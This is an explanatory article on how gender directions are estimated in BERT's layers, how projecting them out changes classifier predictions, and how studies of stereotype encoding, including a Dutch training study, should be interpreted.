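# Gender directions in BERT and their influence on predictions

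## What is a gender direction, and what kind of model is BERT?

A language model represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A gender direction is a direction in the space of these vectors that separates male words such as "he" and "father" from female words such as "she" and "mother". Researchers can measure how far a vector points towards the male or female end, then remove that component and see whether the model's output changes. Much of this research concerns BERT, a model released by Google in 2018 that turns text into vectors instead of writing new text. If a job classifier built on BERT gives different answers after the removal, gender seems to have influenced the original answers, though this inference depends on what BERT's vectors contain and how the removal changes them.

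### How BERT turns text into vectors

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained the model in two sizes. The smaller, BERT-base, has 110 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It first splits a text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, so that a common word is one piece and a rare one is several, and puts a special token, [CLS], in front. The input layer, numbered 0, gives each piece a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the piece itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second of two sentences. Each of the next twelve layers recomputes every piece's vector through self-attention, a learned weighting of the vectors of the other pieces to its left and right. Each piece therefore has 13 vectors, one per layer, and researchers who study gender in BERT have to choose among them.

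Models that read a whole text in this way are encoders. They are still widely used for search and classification, and BERT-base alone had 90 million downloads in March 2025 (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025, *Seq vs Seq*). Cost is a large part of the reason. Encoders score large volumes of text cheaply and, when trained for a well-defined task, often match much larger text-writing models (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026, *UltraBERT*).

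BERT learned from about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, on two tasks that needed no human labels. In the main task, the training program picked 15% of the word pieces at random, and the model had to predict the originals from the surrounding text. The program replaced 80% of the chosen pieces with a mask symbol, swapped 10% for random pieces and left 10% unchanged. In the other task, the model used the [CLS] vector to predict whether the second of two sentences had followed the first in the original text, which it had in half the cases. Neither task is explicitly about gender, but a model can fill a gap in a sentence about somebody's sister more easily if its vectors encode that the person is female, so there is good reason to expect them to contain this information.

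A developer can use the trained model in two ways. Fine-tuning adds an output layer for the new task and retrains all of BERT's weights. The developer can also leave BERT frozen and train a separate predictor on the vectors it produces. Devlin and colleagues compared the two on a task of labelling names in news text. Fine-tuned BERT-base scored 96.4 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms. A predictor on frozen vectors scored 96.1 with the top four layers together, 94.9 with the last layer alone and 91.0 with the input layer. Freezing thus reduces accuracy only slightly on such a task. It also helps in studying gender, because fine-tuning changes the vectors and a direction found beforehand may no longer fit.

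Many classifiers use the [CLS] vector to represent a whole text. BERT's developers warn in a footnote that without fine-tuning it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence, because it was trained only for the next-sentence task. In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) nonetheless feed the frozen [CLS] vector from layer 11 or 12 to a small network with 200 hidden units, which learns to score the emotion in tweets. They keep the network small so that any gender bias in its scores can be traced to BERT.

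### From word pairs to a direction

The method is older than BERT. Earlier systems used static word vectors, meaning that each word had the same vector in every sentence. Researchers had noticed that differences between these vectors capture relations between words. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that the same arithmetic produces the analogy in their title. They worked mainly with 300-number vectors learned from Google News articles.

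Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a rough gender direction. Among occupations, homemaker, nurse and receptionist lay furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper and protégé furthest towards "he". American crowd workers rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions, where 1 means identical rankings. The positions also had a correlation of 0.81 with those in a second set of vectors, which another algorithm had produced from web pages.

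A single pair is unreliable because its words can have other meanings and associations. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, for example, and "grandfather" is a verb in "to grandfather a regulation." Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences between the words in ten pairs, including woman–man, daughter–son, herself–himself and Mary–John, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. The first axis accounted for most of the variation, far more than any other, and they used its unit vector g as the gender direction.

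Any word vector w then splits into a gender component, (w·g)g, and a remainder. The split shows how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender, which was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". Across 327 occupation words, the average alignment with g, ignoring sign, was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. A random direction in 300 dimensions would give a little under 0.05, so occupation words do align with gender, but the gender component is a small part of a typical occupation's vector.

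BERT has no single vector for "nurse" to project onto a gender direction, because in every layer above layer 0 a word's vector is influenced by the neighbouring words. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vector changes between sentences. In BERT, the vectors for the same word grew less alike towards the upper layers, and on average one static vector could explain less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors within a layer. A difference such as "she" minus "he" therefore depends on the sentences the two words came from, and it has to be computed separately for each layer because each layer has its own vector space. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect inconsistent directions for this reason, and researchers have devised several ways of estimating a stable one.

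### The projection score and removal

However a researcher estimates the direction, the arithmetic that follows is the same. Let x be a representation and b a gender direction of length 1. The projection score is the inner product x·b: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. Removal subtracts the component along b:

x′ = x − (x·b)b

The new vector x′ has a score of zero, and the part of x at right angles to b is unchanged. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the formula in this form, while Bolukbasi and colleagues also rescale the result to length 1.

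Suppose the gender direction is b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a word's vector is x = (2, 1, 3). The score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.0. Removing the direction subtracts 2.0 × b = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from x and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3).

Now suppose that a linear predictor with weights w = (1, 0, 0.5) turns the vector into, say, an anger score. Before removal it gives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and afterwards 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3. The drop of 1.2 is the word's projection score, 2.0, times the predictor's own weight along the direction, w·b = 0.6. This holds for every linear predictor:

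change in prediction = (x·b) × (w·b)

A predictor with weights (0.8, −0.6, 0.5) has w·b = 0, so it gives 2.5 both before and after removal, although the vector has lost the same component. Removing the direction changes a prediction only if the predictor uses that direction, so a strong gender direction in BERT does not by itself mean that any particular system depends on it.

Both BERT and the predictor's training data can contribute to a change. The score x·b comes from BERT, but a predictor on top of frozen BERT learns its weights from training examples. If the tweets labelled as fearful mention women more often, the predictor may put weight on b for that reason. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that their predictor is so simple that the bias in its output must come from BERT. Simplicity does limit what the predictor can add, but the predictor still supplies one of the two factors in the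 product. Their network is also nonlinear, so its changes do not reduce to a single multiplication. Removing b still changes nothing if none of the network's first-layer weights has a component along b.

The sign of a score also doesn't reliably show whether a word leans female (positive) or male (negative), because zero may not be neutral. In the Google News vectors, both "male" and "female" fell on the female side of zero, with "female" further out. Such offsets are more likely in BERT. Ethayarajh found that the vectors of all words in its layers crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly around the origin, so they have a common component, and part of it may lie along b. The difference between two scores is informative, as is the side of a fitted cut-off on which a score falls. Bhardwaj and colleagues fit such a cut-off for each layer from known male and female words.

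### Three things that go by the name of bias

Researchers use "gender bias" for at least three things, and a gender direction relates to each differently. The least objectionable is gender information that is part of a word's meaning, as in "woman" or "waitress". *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) calls this factual gender. For example, a model that completes "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she" is correct because a sister is female. Names are a borderline case, which the paper counts as factual while conceding that a name can mislead.

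Stereotypical gender is a guess based on association. In "The nurse is nice, isn't she", the word "she" reflects an association between nurses and women, since the meaning of "nurse" doesn't include gender. Such associations can differ between cultures and periods. They can also conflict with the gender stated in a sentence. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) gives the example "She is a plumber", in which the pronoun is female but the occupation is stereotypically male.

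A gender direction reflects both factual and stereotypical gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition and for words that are associated with one gender by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". They then classified each word by whether its vector lay closer to "she" or to "he". The method was right for 92% of the first list and 89% of the second, so subtracting the direction affects both kinds of word. With static vectors, they could exempt words that are gendered by definition, so that "mother" kept its gender component and "nurse" lost it. BERT's [CLS] vector represents a whole sentence, so if the sentence contains both words, the component cannot be removed for one and kept for the other.

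Unequal treatment by a system is a separate matter, because it concerns what happens to people. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) distinguish allocational harms, where a system distributes resources or opportunities such as credit or jobs unfairly between groups, from representational harms, where it demeans a group, portrays it less favourably or fails to recognise that it exists. Stereotyping is a representational harm, and they argue that it is harmful in its own right. They also found that researchers often cite one kind of harm as motivation but study the other. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Papers on word vectors were especially likely to cite effects on hiring or search that nobody had measured.

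In the founding paper on gender directions, Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a hypothetical search for computer science students in which word vectors lead the engine to rank John's page above Mary's, though the pages differ only in the name. They measured the vectors but not a search engine, so one term of the product formula is missing, the weight that the ranking system would place on the direction.

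### Two genders only

Almost all of this work treats gender as having two values. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 papers on gender bias in language technology and found that 159 treated gender as binary (118 of the 126 in their first round and 41 of the 50 later papers they sampled). About half the papers did not explicitly define gender. This has improved somewhat since, at least in research on multilingual models. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) counts 72 studies (68%) that represent only male and female, 18 that include non-binary identities and eight that include transgender ones.

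The usual model of gender, which Devinney and colleagues call the "folk" understanding, treats it as binary, fixed for life and readable from the body. It leaves out non-binary, transgender and intersex people. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) find that the 2016 method relies on this understanding. The method deliberately preserves "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer" as an appropriate she–he pair, which assumes that nobody with ovaries could be "he". They also tested 16 language models, including RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and found that most associate gender words with sex characteristics. Some associated those characteristics more strongly with random non-human nouns than with words such as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer".

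A gender direction has no separate place for non-binary genders because subtracting male words from female ones gives an axis that runs only between male and female. A word for a non-binary person that falls in the middle gets the same projection score as "table", so the score doesn't distinguish a third gender from no gender. The method also requires a language that marks the contrast between male and female. Finnish uses one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she", so "She was timid" and "He was timid" both become *Hän oli arka*, which leaves no difference to compute.

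## How are gender directions found in BERT's layers?

To find a gender direction in BERT, researchers start with sentences that contain clearly gendered words, such as "she" and "uncle". BERT produces a vector for each occurrence of these words at every layer, and researchers use a formula to combine the vectors from one layer into a single direction. They have used five such formulas on BERT and similar models, and the results do not always agree.

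Suppose three female words have the two-dimensional vectors (−4, −1), (0, −1) and (4, −1), and three male words have (−4, 1), (0, 1) and (4, 1). The second coordinate represents gender. The first varies much more but has nothing to do with gender (it might separate family words from royal titles), so a good formula for the gender direction should return the vertical axis.

### Differences between paired words

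Bhardwaj and colleagues adapted the 2016 word-pair method to BERT. They took nine of its ten pairs and added queen–king and aunt–uncle. They then wrote two sentences, one with the 11 female words close together and the other with the male words in their place, keeping all other words the same. Using so many words of one gender is meant to hold the context steady and give a consistent direction.

Let fᵢ and mᵢ be the vectors that a layer produces for the i-th word of the female and the male sentence. The difference

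dᵢ = fᵢ − mᵢ

should cancel whatever the two sentences share, such as the word's position, and leave mainly gender. As in the 2016 method, the first axis from a principal component analysis (PCA) of these differences is the gender direction, here one for each layer. The later axes, each at right angles to those before it, account for less and less of the variation. An axis has no preferred sign, so the researcher also has to decide which end is female, for instance by checking that "she" minus "he" has a positive score.

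Only 11 of the differences come from gendered words, which is very few for a space of 768 dimensions. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found that adding more pairs made the main direction harder to identify.

To test the directions, they fitted a cut-off on 444 gendered words and used it to classify 999 others. The first axis separated male from female words well at every layer. In the middle layers, the second axis did about as well. They attribute this to overlap, because the second axis becomes more similar to the main direction of layer 0 there. But the two axes of a layer are at right angles, so removing the first doesn't change any score on the second. If the second axis also separates male from female words, removing only the first leaves gender information behind.

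### What centring removes

PCA normally begins by centring the vectors, which means subtracting their average from each one. With difference vectors, this can remove the gender signal. In the six-point example, pairing each female word with the male word directly above it gives the same difference, (0, −2), three times. The average is also (0, −2), so centring leaves three zero vectors, from which PCA can't find an axis.

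Real differences are noisier, which makes the error harder to notice. Suppose they are (1, −2), (0, −2) and (−1, −2). Centring turns them into (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0), so PCA returns the horizontal axis, which captures only noise. Without centring, the squared entries add up to 12 vertically and 2 horizontally, so the first axis is correctly vertical.

The founding paper, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, describes the PCA inconsistently. One section applies it to the ten difference vectors, but a later formula subtracts from each word's vector the midpoint of its pair. Responsibly, a software library that reimplements the method, follows the original code, and according to a comment in the library, the first description is a mistake. For a pair x and y, the code enters both (x − y)/2 and (y − x)/2 into the PCA. These two vectors average to zero, so centring has no effect, and the PCA gives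 the same axis as an uncentred PCA of the differences. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair-centred formula on four recent text-generating models.

Bhardwaj and colleagues do not specify whether they centred the differences. They quite possibly did, since they rank their axes by explained variance and common PCA software centres by default. If so, one feature of their design may have preserved the gender direction. Their set of differences also includes the neutral words that both sentences share, and at layer 0 these differences are exactly zero. Adding three zero vectors to the three copies of (0, −2) moves the average to (0, −1). Centring then leaves three vectors at (0, −1) and three at (0, 1), so the main axis is vertical again. In higher layers, the neutral words' vectors also contain gender information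 from neighbouring words, so the contrast is probably weaker. The good separation at every layer suggests that the directions did capture gender, but repeating the method with the gendered words alone and a standard PCA could give a very different result.

Centring also means that the gender subspace may not pass through the origin, as *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) points out for static vectors. The usual removal formula does not account for any such offset.

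### The main axis of the gendered words

A simpler formula doesn't require pairs. The researcher collects the vectors of many gendered words and takes the first principal component of the vectors themselves. Liang, Dufter and Schütze tested this on BERT in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, under the name "hard debiasing". The formula doesn't use the words' genders, so it works only if gender is the main way in which these words differ.

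In the six-point example, the squared coordinates add up to 64 horizontally and 6 vertically, so the first principal component is the horizontal axis, which accounts for 91% of the variation. This axis does not separate the genders, because both have the same three positions on it, −4, 0 and 4. Removing it would destroy the unrelated information and leave the gender information intact.

Liang and colleagues make the same objection using their own artificial points. In BERT, removing the axis still narrowed the gap between "he" and "she" in the model's predictions, so the formula worked much better there than the example suggests. Gender thus seems to account for much of the variation among gendered words in BERT, though the formula doesn't guarantee this.

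### DensRay and the difference between the means

The other three formulas use the gender of each word but do not require pairs. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, introduced one of them, DensRay, for static vectors, and Liang and colleagues applied it to BERT. It compares every gendered word v with every other gendered word w and looks for the direction q, of length 1, that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

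α × [sum of (q·(v − w))² over pairs of different gender] − β × [sum of (q·(v − w))² over pairs of the same gender]

The first sum is large if the genders lie far apart along q, and the second is large if words of one gender are widely spread along it. The weights α and β set the balance between the two. (The sentence that introduces the formula in the BERT paper has the two kinds of pair the wrong way round, but the formula itself is right.)

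The solution needs no trial and error. The quantity equals qᵀAq, where

A = α Σ_different (v − w)(v − w)ᵀ − β Σ_same (v − w)(v − w)ᵀ

and (v − w)(v − w)ᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of v − w. For a symmetric matrix such as A, the best q is the top eigenvector, the direction that belongs to the matrix's largest eigenvalue. An earlier method, Densifier, used distances that were not squared and had to approach its solution step by step. Dufter and Schütze found that the two predicted the sentiment and concreteness of unseen words equally well, but that Densifier's results were less stable from one sample of training words to another.

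In the six-point example, counting each pair in both orders, the squared horizontal distances add up to 384 between the genders and 384 within them. The squared vertical distances add up to 72 between the genders and 0 within them. With weights of 0.5, the horizontal sums cancel and the vertical sums leave 36, so the top eigenvector is vertical.

A still simpler formula gives the same answer. The researcher averages all the female vectors and all the male vectors and subtracts one mean from the other:

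δ = μ_female − μ_male

The gender direction is δ scaled to length 1. In the example, the means are (0, −1) and (0, 1), so δ is the vertical vector (0, −2). If the words come in complete pairs, δ is also the average of the pair differences, which a centred PCA of those differences subtracts.

It is no accident that DensRay and the mean difference agree here. Suppose there are n vectors of each gender, and let S be the sum of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over all vectors x, where μ is the mean of the vector's own gender. The sum over pairs of different gender then comes to 2nS + 2n²δδᵀ, and the sum over pairs of the same gender to 2nS. With both weights at 0.5, S cancels and

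A = n²δδᵀ

The top eigenvector of this matrix is δ scaled to length 1. Liang and colleagues used equal numbers of male and female occurrences and set both weights to 0.5, so their DensRay directions should be the same as the mean differences of the same vectors, scaled to length 1. DensRay's penalty on spread within a gender affects the direction only if the groups differ in size or the weights differ.

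### The weights of a classifier

The last formula comes from training a linear classifier to tell female vectors from male ones. Klein and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary so as to leave the widest possible gap between the two groups. It predicts "male" for a vector x if

w·x + c > 0

and "female" otherwise. The weight vector w is at right angles to the boundary, and they take it as the gender direction. In the six-point example the widest gap lies between the rows at −1 and 1, so w is vertical.

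Klein and colleagues put all occurrences of a word in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier's test accuracy shows whether the direction generalizes to words it was not trained on. Their gender score is w·x without the constant c, so a word can score on the male side of zero even when the classifier labels it female. This matters for any result that depends on the sign of the score.

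An SVM and a mean difference can give different directions because they depend on different vectors. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that only the vectors on the outside of each group determine the SVM's boundary. Suppose ten more female words lie at (3, −1) and ten more male words at (−3, 1). They fall between the existing points of their rows, so the SVM still gives the vertical axis. Removing that axis leaves the horizontal coordinate, which still classifies 23 of the 26 words correctly if every word to the right of zero is counted as female. The mean difference includes the new words, so it tilts towards the horizontal, and removing it gives both genders the same mean.

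The mean has the opposite weakness, since a single outlier can move it. If the male word at (4, 1) in the original example moves to (16, 1), the difference between the means becomes (−4, −2), about 63 degrees away from the vertical, while the SVM's direction doesn't change. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the mean with a many-dimensional version of the median, which resists outliers but takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions. They recommend the mean for practical use.

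The classifier may make better predictions for unseen words. In Dufter and Schütze's tests on static vectors, words' positions along an SVM's direction had an average rank correlation of 0.618 with human scores for sentiment and concreteness, compared with 0.581 for DensRay. But a direction that predicts gender well is not necessarily the best one to remove, as the example with the 20 additional words illustrates.

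### Words, sentences and layers

Researchers also differ in the vectors that they feed into the formulas.

| Work | Gendered words | Sentences | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 11 pairs | two constructed sentences | PCA of differences |
| Liang and colleagues | 23 female, 23 male | 5,000 occurrences in Wikipedia (BERT-base) | DensRay; PCA of the words |
| Klein and colleagues | 60 Dutch pairs | 200 occurrences per word in books | SVM |
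| An and colleagues | 9 pairs | 3,000 Wikipedia sentences per word, plus copies with the genders swapped | pair-centred PCA |

Constructed sentences control the context because only the gendered words differ. However, the direction depends on very little text, and that text is unlike ordinary writing, because few real sentences mention a queen, an aunt and a daughter within a few words of one another.

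In natural sentences, "he" may occur more often in passages about sport and "she" in passages about families. The average vectors of the two words will then differ in topic as well as gender, and every formula that uses the labels will mix the two. Using equal numbers of male and female occurrences does not prevent this. An and colleagues deal with it by swapping the gendered words in each sentence, so that both words of a pair appear in the same 6,000 contexts. However, this mechanical swap can produce ungrammatical sentences, which then supply some of the vectors. Their list pairs "her" with "his", so the male vector for "I saw her" comes from "I saw his".

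Ambiguous words cause problems in any kind of sentence. Dutch *zij* means both "she" and "they", and *haar* means both "her" and "hair", so Klein and colleagues left both out. Their corpus labels parts of speech, so they could have kept only the occurrences with the right meaning. They chose not to because all meanings of a word share one vector at BERT's input, and traces of the wrong meaning could remain in the higher layers. As a result, the most common female pronoun in Dutch isn't used to define the direction. An and colleagues dropped the pair Mary–John because they wanted to study first names, and a direction defined partly by names would have made that test circular.

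The choice of words measurably affects the results even with static vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues classified the crowd workers' words using she–he and each of their nine other pairs. Among words that are gendered by definition, daughter–son and herself–himself classified 93% correctly, her–his and female–male 84%, and Mary–John only 75%. Among stereotypically gendered words, female–male was the least accurate pair, at 75%, while Mary–John reached 87%. A direction based on names may therefore reflect stereotypes more strongly than one based on family words.

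BERT splits some words into several pieces, so these words have more than one vector. Klein and colleagues average the vectors of a word's pieces, as do An and colleagues. Bhardwaj and colleagues subtract two sentences position by position, which works only if the two words of each pair have the same number of pieces. Otherwise, all later words are misaligned.

The choice of layer depends on what the direction is for. Klein and colleagues use only the last layer, while the two studies that remove gender inside BERT need a direction for every layer they alter. Removing gender at one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, so directions computed on the original model no longer fit later layers exactly. Liang and colleagues accept this mismatch to save computing time, while Bhardwaj and colleagues recompute each layer's direction after removing those in the layers below.

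### How well do the directions agree?

None of these studies compares all five formulas on the same BERT layer, but there are several partial comparisons. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022) make the most direct one in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*. They gave BERT-base a known bias by assigning each of 258 occupations a probability of appearing with a male pronoun and fine-tuning the model on sentences that followed these probabilities. They repeated this with different probabilities to produce 330 models, then checked how well gender scores for the occupations recovered the probabilities in the training data.

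Scores based on the mean difference did so moderately well, with an average R² of about 0.4 (1 would be a perfect fit), while scores based on a PCA direction reached only about 0.1. Yet the two directions were close together. The average angle between them was 10.9, presumably in degrees, in models where both scores worked about equally well, and 17.6 in models where the PCA score did clearly worse. Angles this small suggest that centring had not removed the signal from the PCA direction, since removing it would have left the two directions nearly at right angles.

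Schröder and colleagues conclude that the mean difference is preferable. The angles support a link between the direction and the quality of the scores, but the PCA-based score may have done poorly partly because it ignores the sign, so it measures how strongly an occupation is gendered but not which way. Even the better score recovered the bias much less well than having the model fill in the pronoun.

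Most evidence on word lists comes from static vectors. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction of an earlier study, took lists of female words that different papers had used for the same purpose and measured how close each list was to the word "unpleasantness". The results varied greatly between lists. The study also shuffled word pairs so that their members no longer matched. In some exceptional cases, the first principal component explained more of the variation for the shuffled pairs than for the true ones. A dominant first component is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents gender, although many papers rely on it.

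There is also no agreed standard for how much of the variation the first component should explain. Responsibly stops with an error if it explains less than half. In the four models that An and colleagues studied, it explained between 32% and 42%, so none of them would have passed. They also ran a more informative test, predicting whether a first name is mostly female or mostly male from its projection score alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, the score gave the right answer for 75.2% of names, almost as many as the name's entire vector (75.5%), while the second component did no better than chance. For Mistral-7B, the score lost some information. It was right for 67.8% of names, compared with 74.0% for the entire vector. How much of a model's gender information a single direction captures therefore depends on the model, even when the words, sentences and formula are the same.

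Gender directions can also be similar across languages. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) trained a series of 100 gender classifiers in English and another in French, removing each classifier's direction before training the next. The first English and French directions had a cosine similarity of 0.777, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity fell to 0.597 for the second pair and 0.453 for the third, and the average over all combinations, ignoring sign, was 0.037. The strongest gender direction is thus largely shared between the two languages, while most of the weaker ones are specific to one language.

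## When does BERT learn gender, and can a sentence override a stereotype?

The directions described so far come from finished models. To see how such a direction forms, Klein and colleagues trained a BERT on Dutch books and fitted a new gender direction at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They then tested whether a sentence such as "The woman is a plumber" moves the vector for "plumber" to the female side. The sentences mostly did not do this unless the job word had a female ending. How to interpret this result depends on where the neutral point of the score lies and how far the direction reflects Dutch grammar instead of stereotypes.

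### How gender emerges during training

The corpus consisted of 508 books with about 26 million words, less than a hundredth of the text used to train the original BERT. Training ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The classifier that supplies the gender direction started at chance, with about 50% accuracy. It passed 68% by the end of the second epoch and levelled off just above 92% after epoch 20.

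The model also got better at Dutch in general at about the same time. Its error in predicting masked words fell steeply at first, dropped suddenly between epochs 16 and 20, and then declined slowly. Gender thus seems to have become separable as part of the model learning the language, not later.

Studies of text-writing models have found a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs for each of five model sizes. The models began to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, and their predictions shifted abruptly towards male words at the same point. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints of larger models. In one with a billion weights, the preference for stereotypical sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards.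 The preference was also stronger for stereotypical word combinations that appeared more often in the training text. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are among the frequent word patterns that a model has to learn to predict text at all. The Dutch curve is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because it covers words that are male or female by definition, such as "father", rather than stereotypes.

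Klein and colleagues modelled their study on *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022), which tracked gender through the training of an English LSTM. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. A classifier on its input vectors reached about 85% accuracy after one epoch and 93% after three. Klein and colleagues infer that BERT encodes gender more gradually. But an epoch was about 90 million words for the LSTM and only about 21 million for the Dutch BERT, which was trained on 80% of the books. BERT also learns only from the masked words it has to fill in, while the LSTM predicts every word. These differences could explain much of the delay.

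In the LSTM study, "nurse", which occurred 783 times in the corpus, began to lean female earlier than "receptionist", which occurred 66 times. At first, a job's gender score depended mainly on how common the word was. Later, the scores correlated at about 0.4 with the shares of men and women in each job in the American workforce.

### Is male information more spread out?

In the LSTM, one dimension of a word's vector predicted gender with about 90% accuracy, almost as well as the entire vector. The Dutch BERT had no such "gender unit". The best of its 768 dimensions, number 211, reached just over 77%, and a classifier that used all the others stayed above 92%. The gender information is therefore not confined to one dimension, but it could still lie largely along one direction, since a direction can combine many dimensions.

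Klein and colleagues also conclude that the model spreads male information over many dimensions and concentrates female information in a few. They trained a separate classifier on each dimension and measured its recall, the share of male or female words it recognised. Male recall was high in many dimensions. Female recall varied much more, from below 0.1 in several groups of dimensions to a maximum of 0.74.

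This is weak evidence, because dimensions that contain no gender information would produce much the same pattern. A classifier with no useful information does best by always choosing the larger group. The training data contained 5,170 male and 4,798 female occurrences, so such a classifier would label every word male, with a male recall of 1 and a female recall of 0. High male recall is evidence of gender information only if female recall is also high.

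The LSTM study offers better support for an asymmetry. It compared a classifier that used only the gender unit with one that used all the other dimensions. The first mainly separated female words from the rest, and the second mainly separated male words. Van der Wal and colleagues relate this to male being the default in language, so a model predicts a female word only when there is explicit evidence for it.

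### The plumber test

For the template test, Klein and colleagues combined subjects such as "she", "the man" and "the aunt" with job words to make 5,148 Dutch sentences of the form "X is a Y". They computed the projection score of the job word's last-layer vector, counting positive scores as male and negative scores as female. They classed a job as stereotypically female if women made up more than half of its Dutch workforce in 2024.

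The score matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of stereotypical sentences and 43.7% of anti-stereotypical ones. These averages mix two kinds of job word. Unmarked words such as *verpleger* ("nurse") were historically male but now also serve as generic terms. Words with a female suffix, such as *verpleegster*, refer only to women, so the test used them only with female subjects. Separating the two kinds, and converting the published accuracies into the share of sentences that scored female, gives a clearer picture:

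| Job word | Male subject | Female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked, mostly men in the job | 7% | 9% |
| Unmarked, mostly women in the job | 60% | 60% |
| Female suffix, mostly men in the job | not tested | 83% |
| Female suffix, mostly women in the job | not tested | 97% |

For unmarked words, the two columns are nearly identical, so the subject had little effect. Changing "the man" to "the woman" hardly affected which side the job word fell on. That depended mostly on the occupation and the suffix.

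The table also shows that unmarked words do not always default to male. Those for mostly female jobs scored female more than half the time, even after a male subject, so the stereotype affected unmarked words more than any general male default did.

The stereotype labels are coarse, because the 50% cut-off puts career advisers (63% women) in the same group as pharmacy assistants (93%), and artists (41%) in the same group as metalworkers (3%). The labels also describe today's workforce, while the model learned from books, which may associate some of these jobs with the other gender. Some of the 40% of scores on the male side in the second row may come from such jobs.

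### Where is the neutral point?

The score leaves out the classifier's intercept c, so zero is not necessarily the boundary between male and female. This omission alone could produce a male default.

Suppose female words have an average score of 1 and male words an average of 3. The classifier puts its boundary halfway, at 2, so its intercept c is −2. Now suppose "plumber" scores 2.8 after "the man is a" and 1.4 after "the woman is a". The classifier would label the second vector female, because 1.4 − 2 is negative. The template test omits the intercept and counts the vector as male, because 1.4 is positive. In this example every word appears male and the subject appears to have no effect, although it moved "plumber" across the classifier's boundary. With a positive intercept, the same omission would produce a female default.

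Klein and colleagues don't give the value of the intercept c, although their appendices cover the model's architecture, training loss, word lists and significance tests. The problem would largely disappear if they had first shifted all vectors so that the midpoint between the genders lay at the origin, but they describe no such step.

BERT's vectors are not centred on the origin, as *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) confirmed, so a large intercept is quite possible. According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), a few "rogue" dimensions account for most of the similarity between vectors in contextual models. Their effect on the gender score depends on their weights in w. A common precaution is to subtract the average vector first, as *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) does before comparing word vectors.

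The LSTM study used the same formula without an intercept and found the opposite skew. The input vectors of job words leaned heavily female, but the network's similarity scores for sentences did not show the same imbalance. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the output masks a real asymmetry in the vectors, but a zero point that isn't neutral would produce the same pattern.

The evidence for a male default depends on an unreported number. The comparison between subjects is more robust, because both columns of the table use the same cut-off. A cut-off far from most scores could still hide a real effect of the subject, which might explain the first row, where almost everything scored male. In the second row, however, 60% of scores fell on one side of zero and 40% on the other in both columns. A substantial shift should have moved some scores across zero, unless few lay near it, so this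 is fairly good evidence that the subject has little effect along this direction.

Subtracting each job's score after "the man" from its score after "the woman" would settle the matter. The intercept cancels out in this difference, which would show how far the sentence moves the word even if the word never crosses a boundary. Restoring the intercept would help less, because a boundary fitted on words such as "father" and "princess" is not necessarily neutral for job words.

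### Grammar and stereotype

Part of the suffix effect is correct. *Verpleegster* means a female nurse, so a female score is not a sign of bias. The way Klein and colleagues built the direction may also have increased the effect. Their female training words include *koningin* ("queen"), *prinses*, *barones* and *hertogin* ("duchess"), which have suffixes that also occur in job words. These four words supplied 445 of the 4,798 female occurrences, about 9%, so the direction may partly detect suffixes. When BERT splits a job word into pieces, the piece with the suffix also enters the averaged vector directly, while the subject's gender can reach the job word only through attention.

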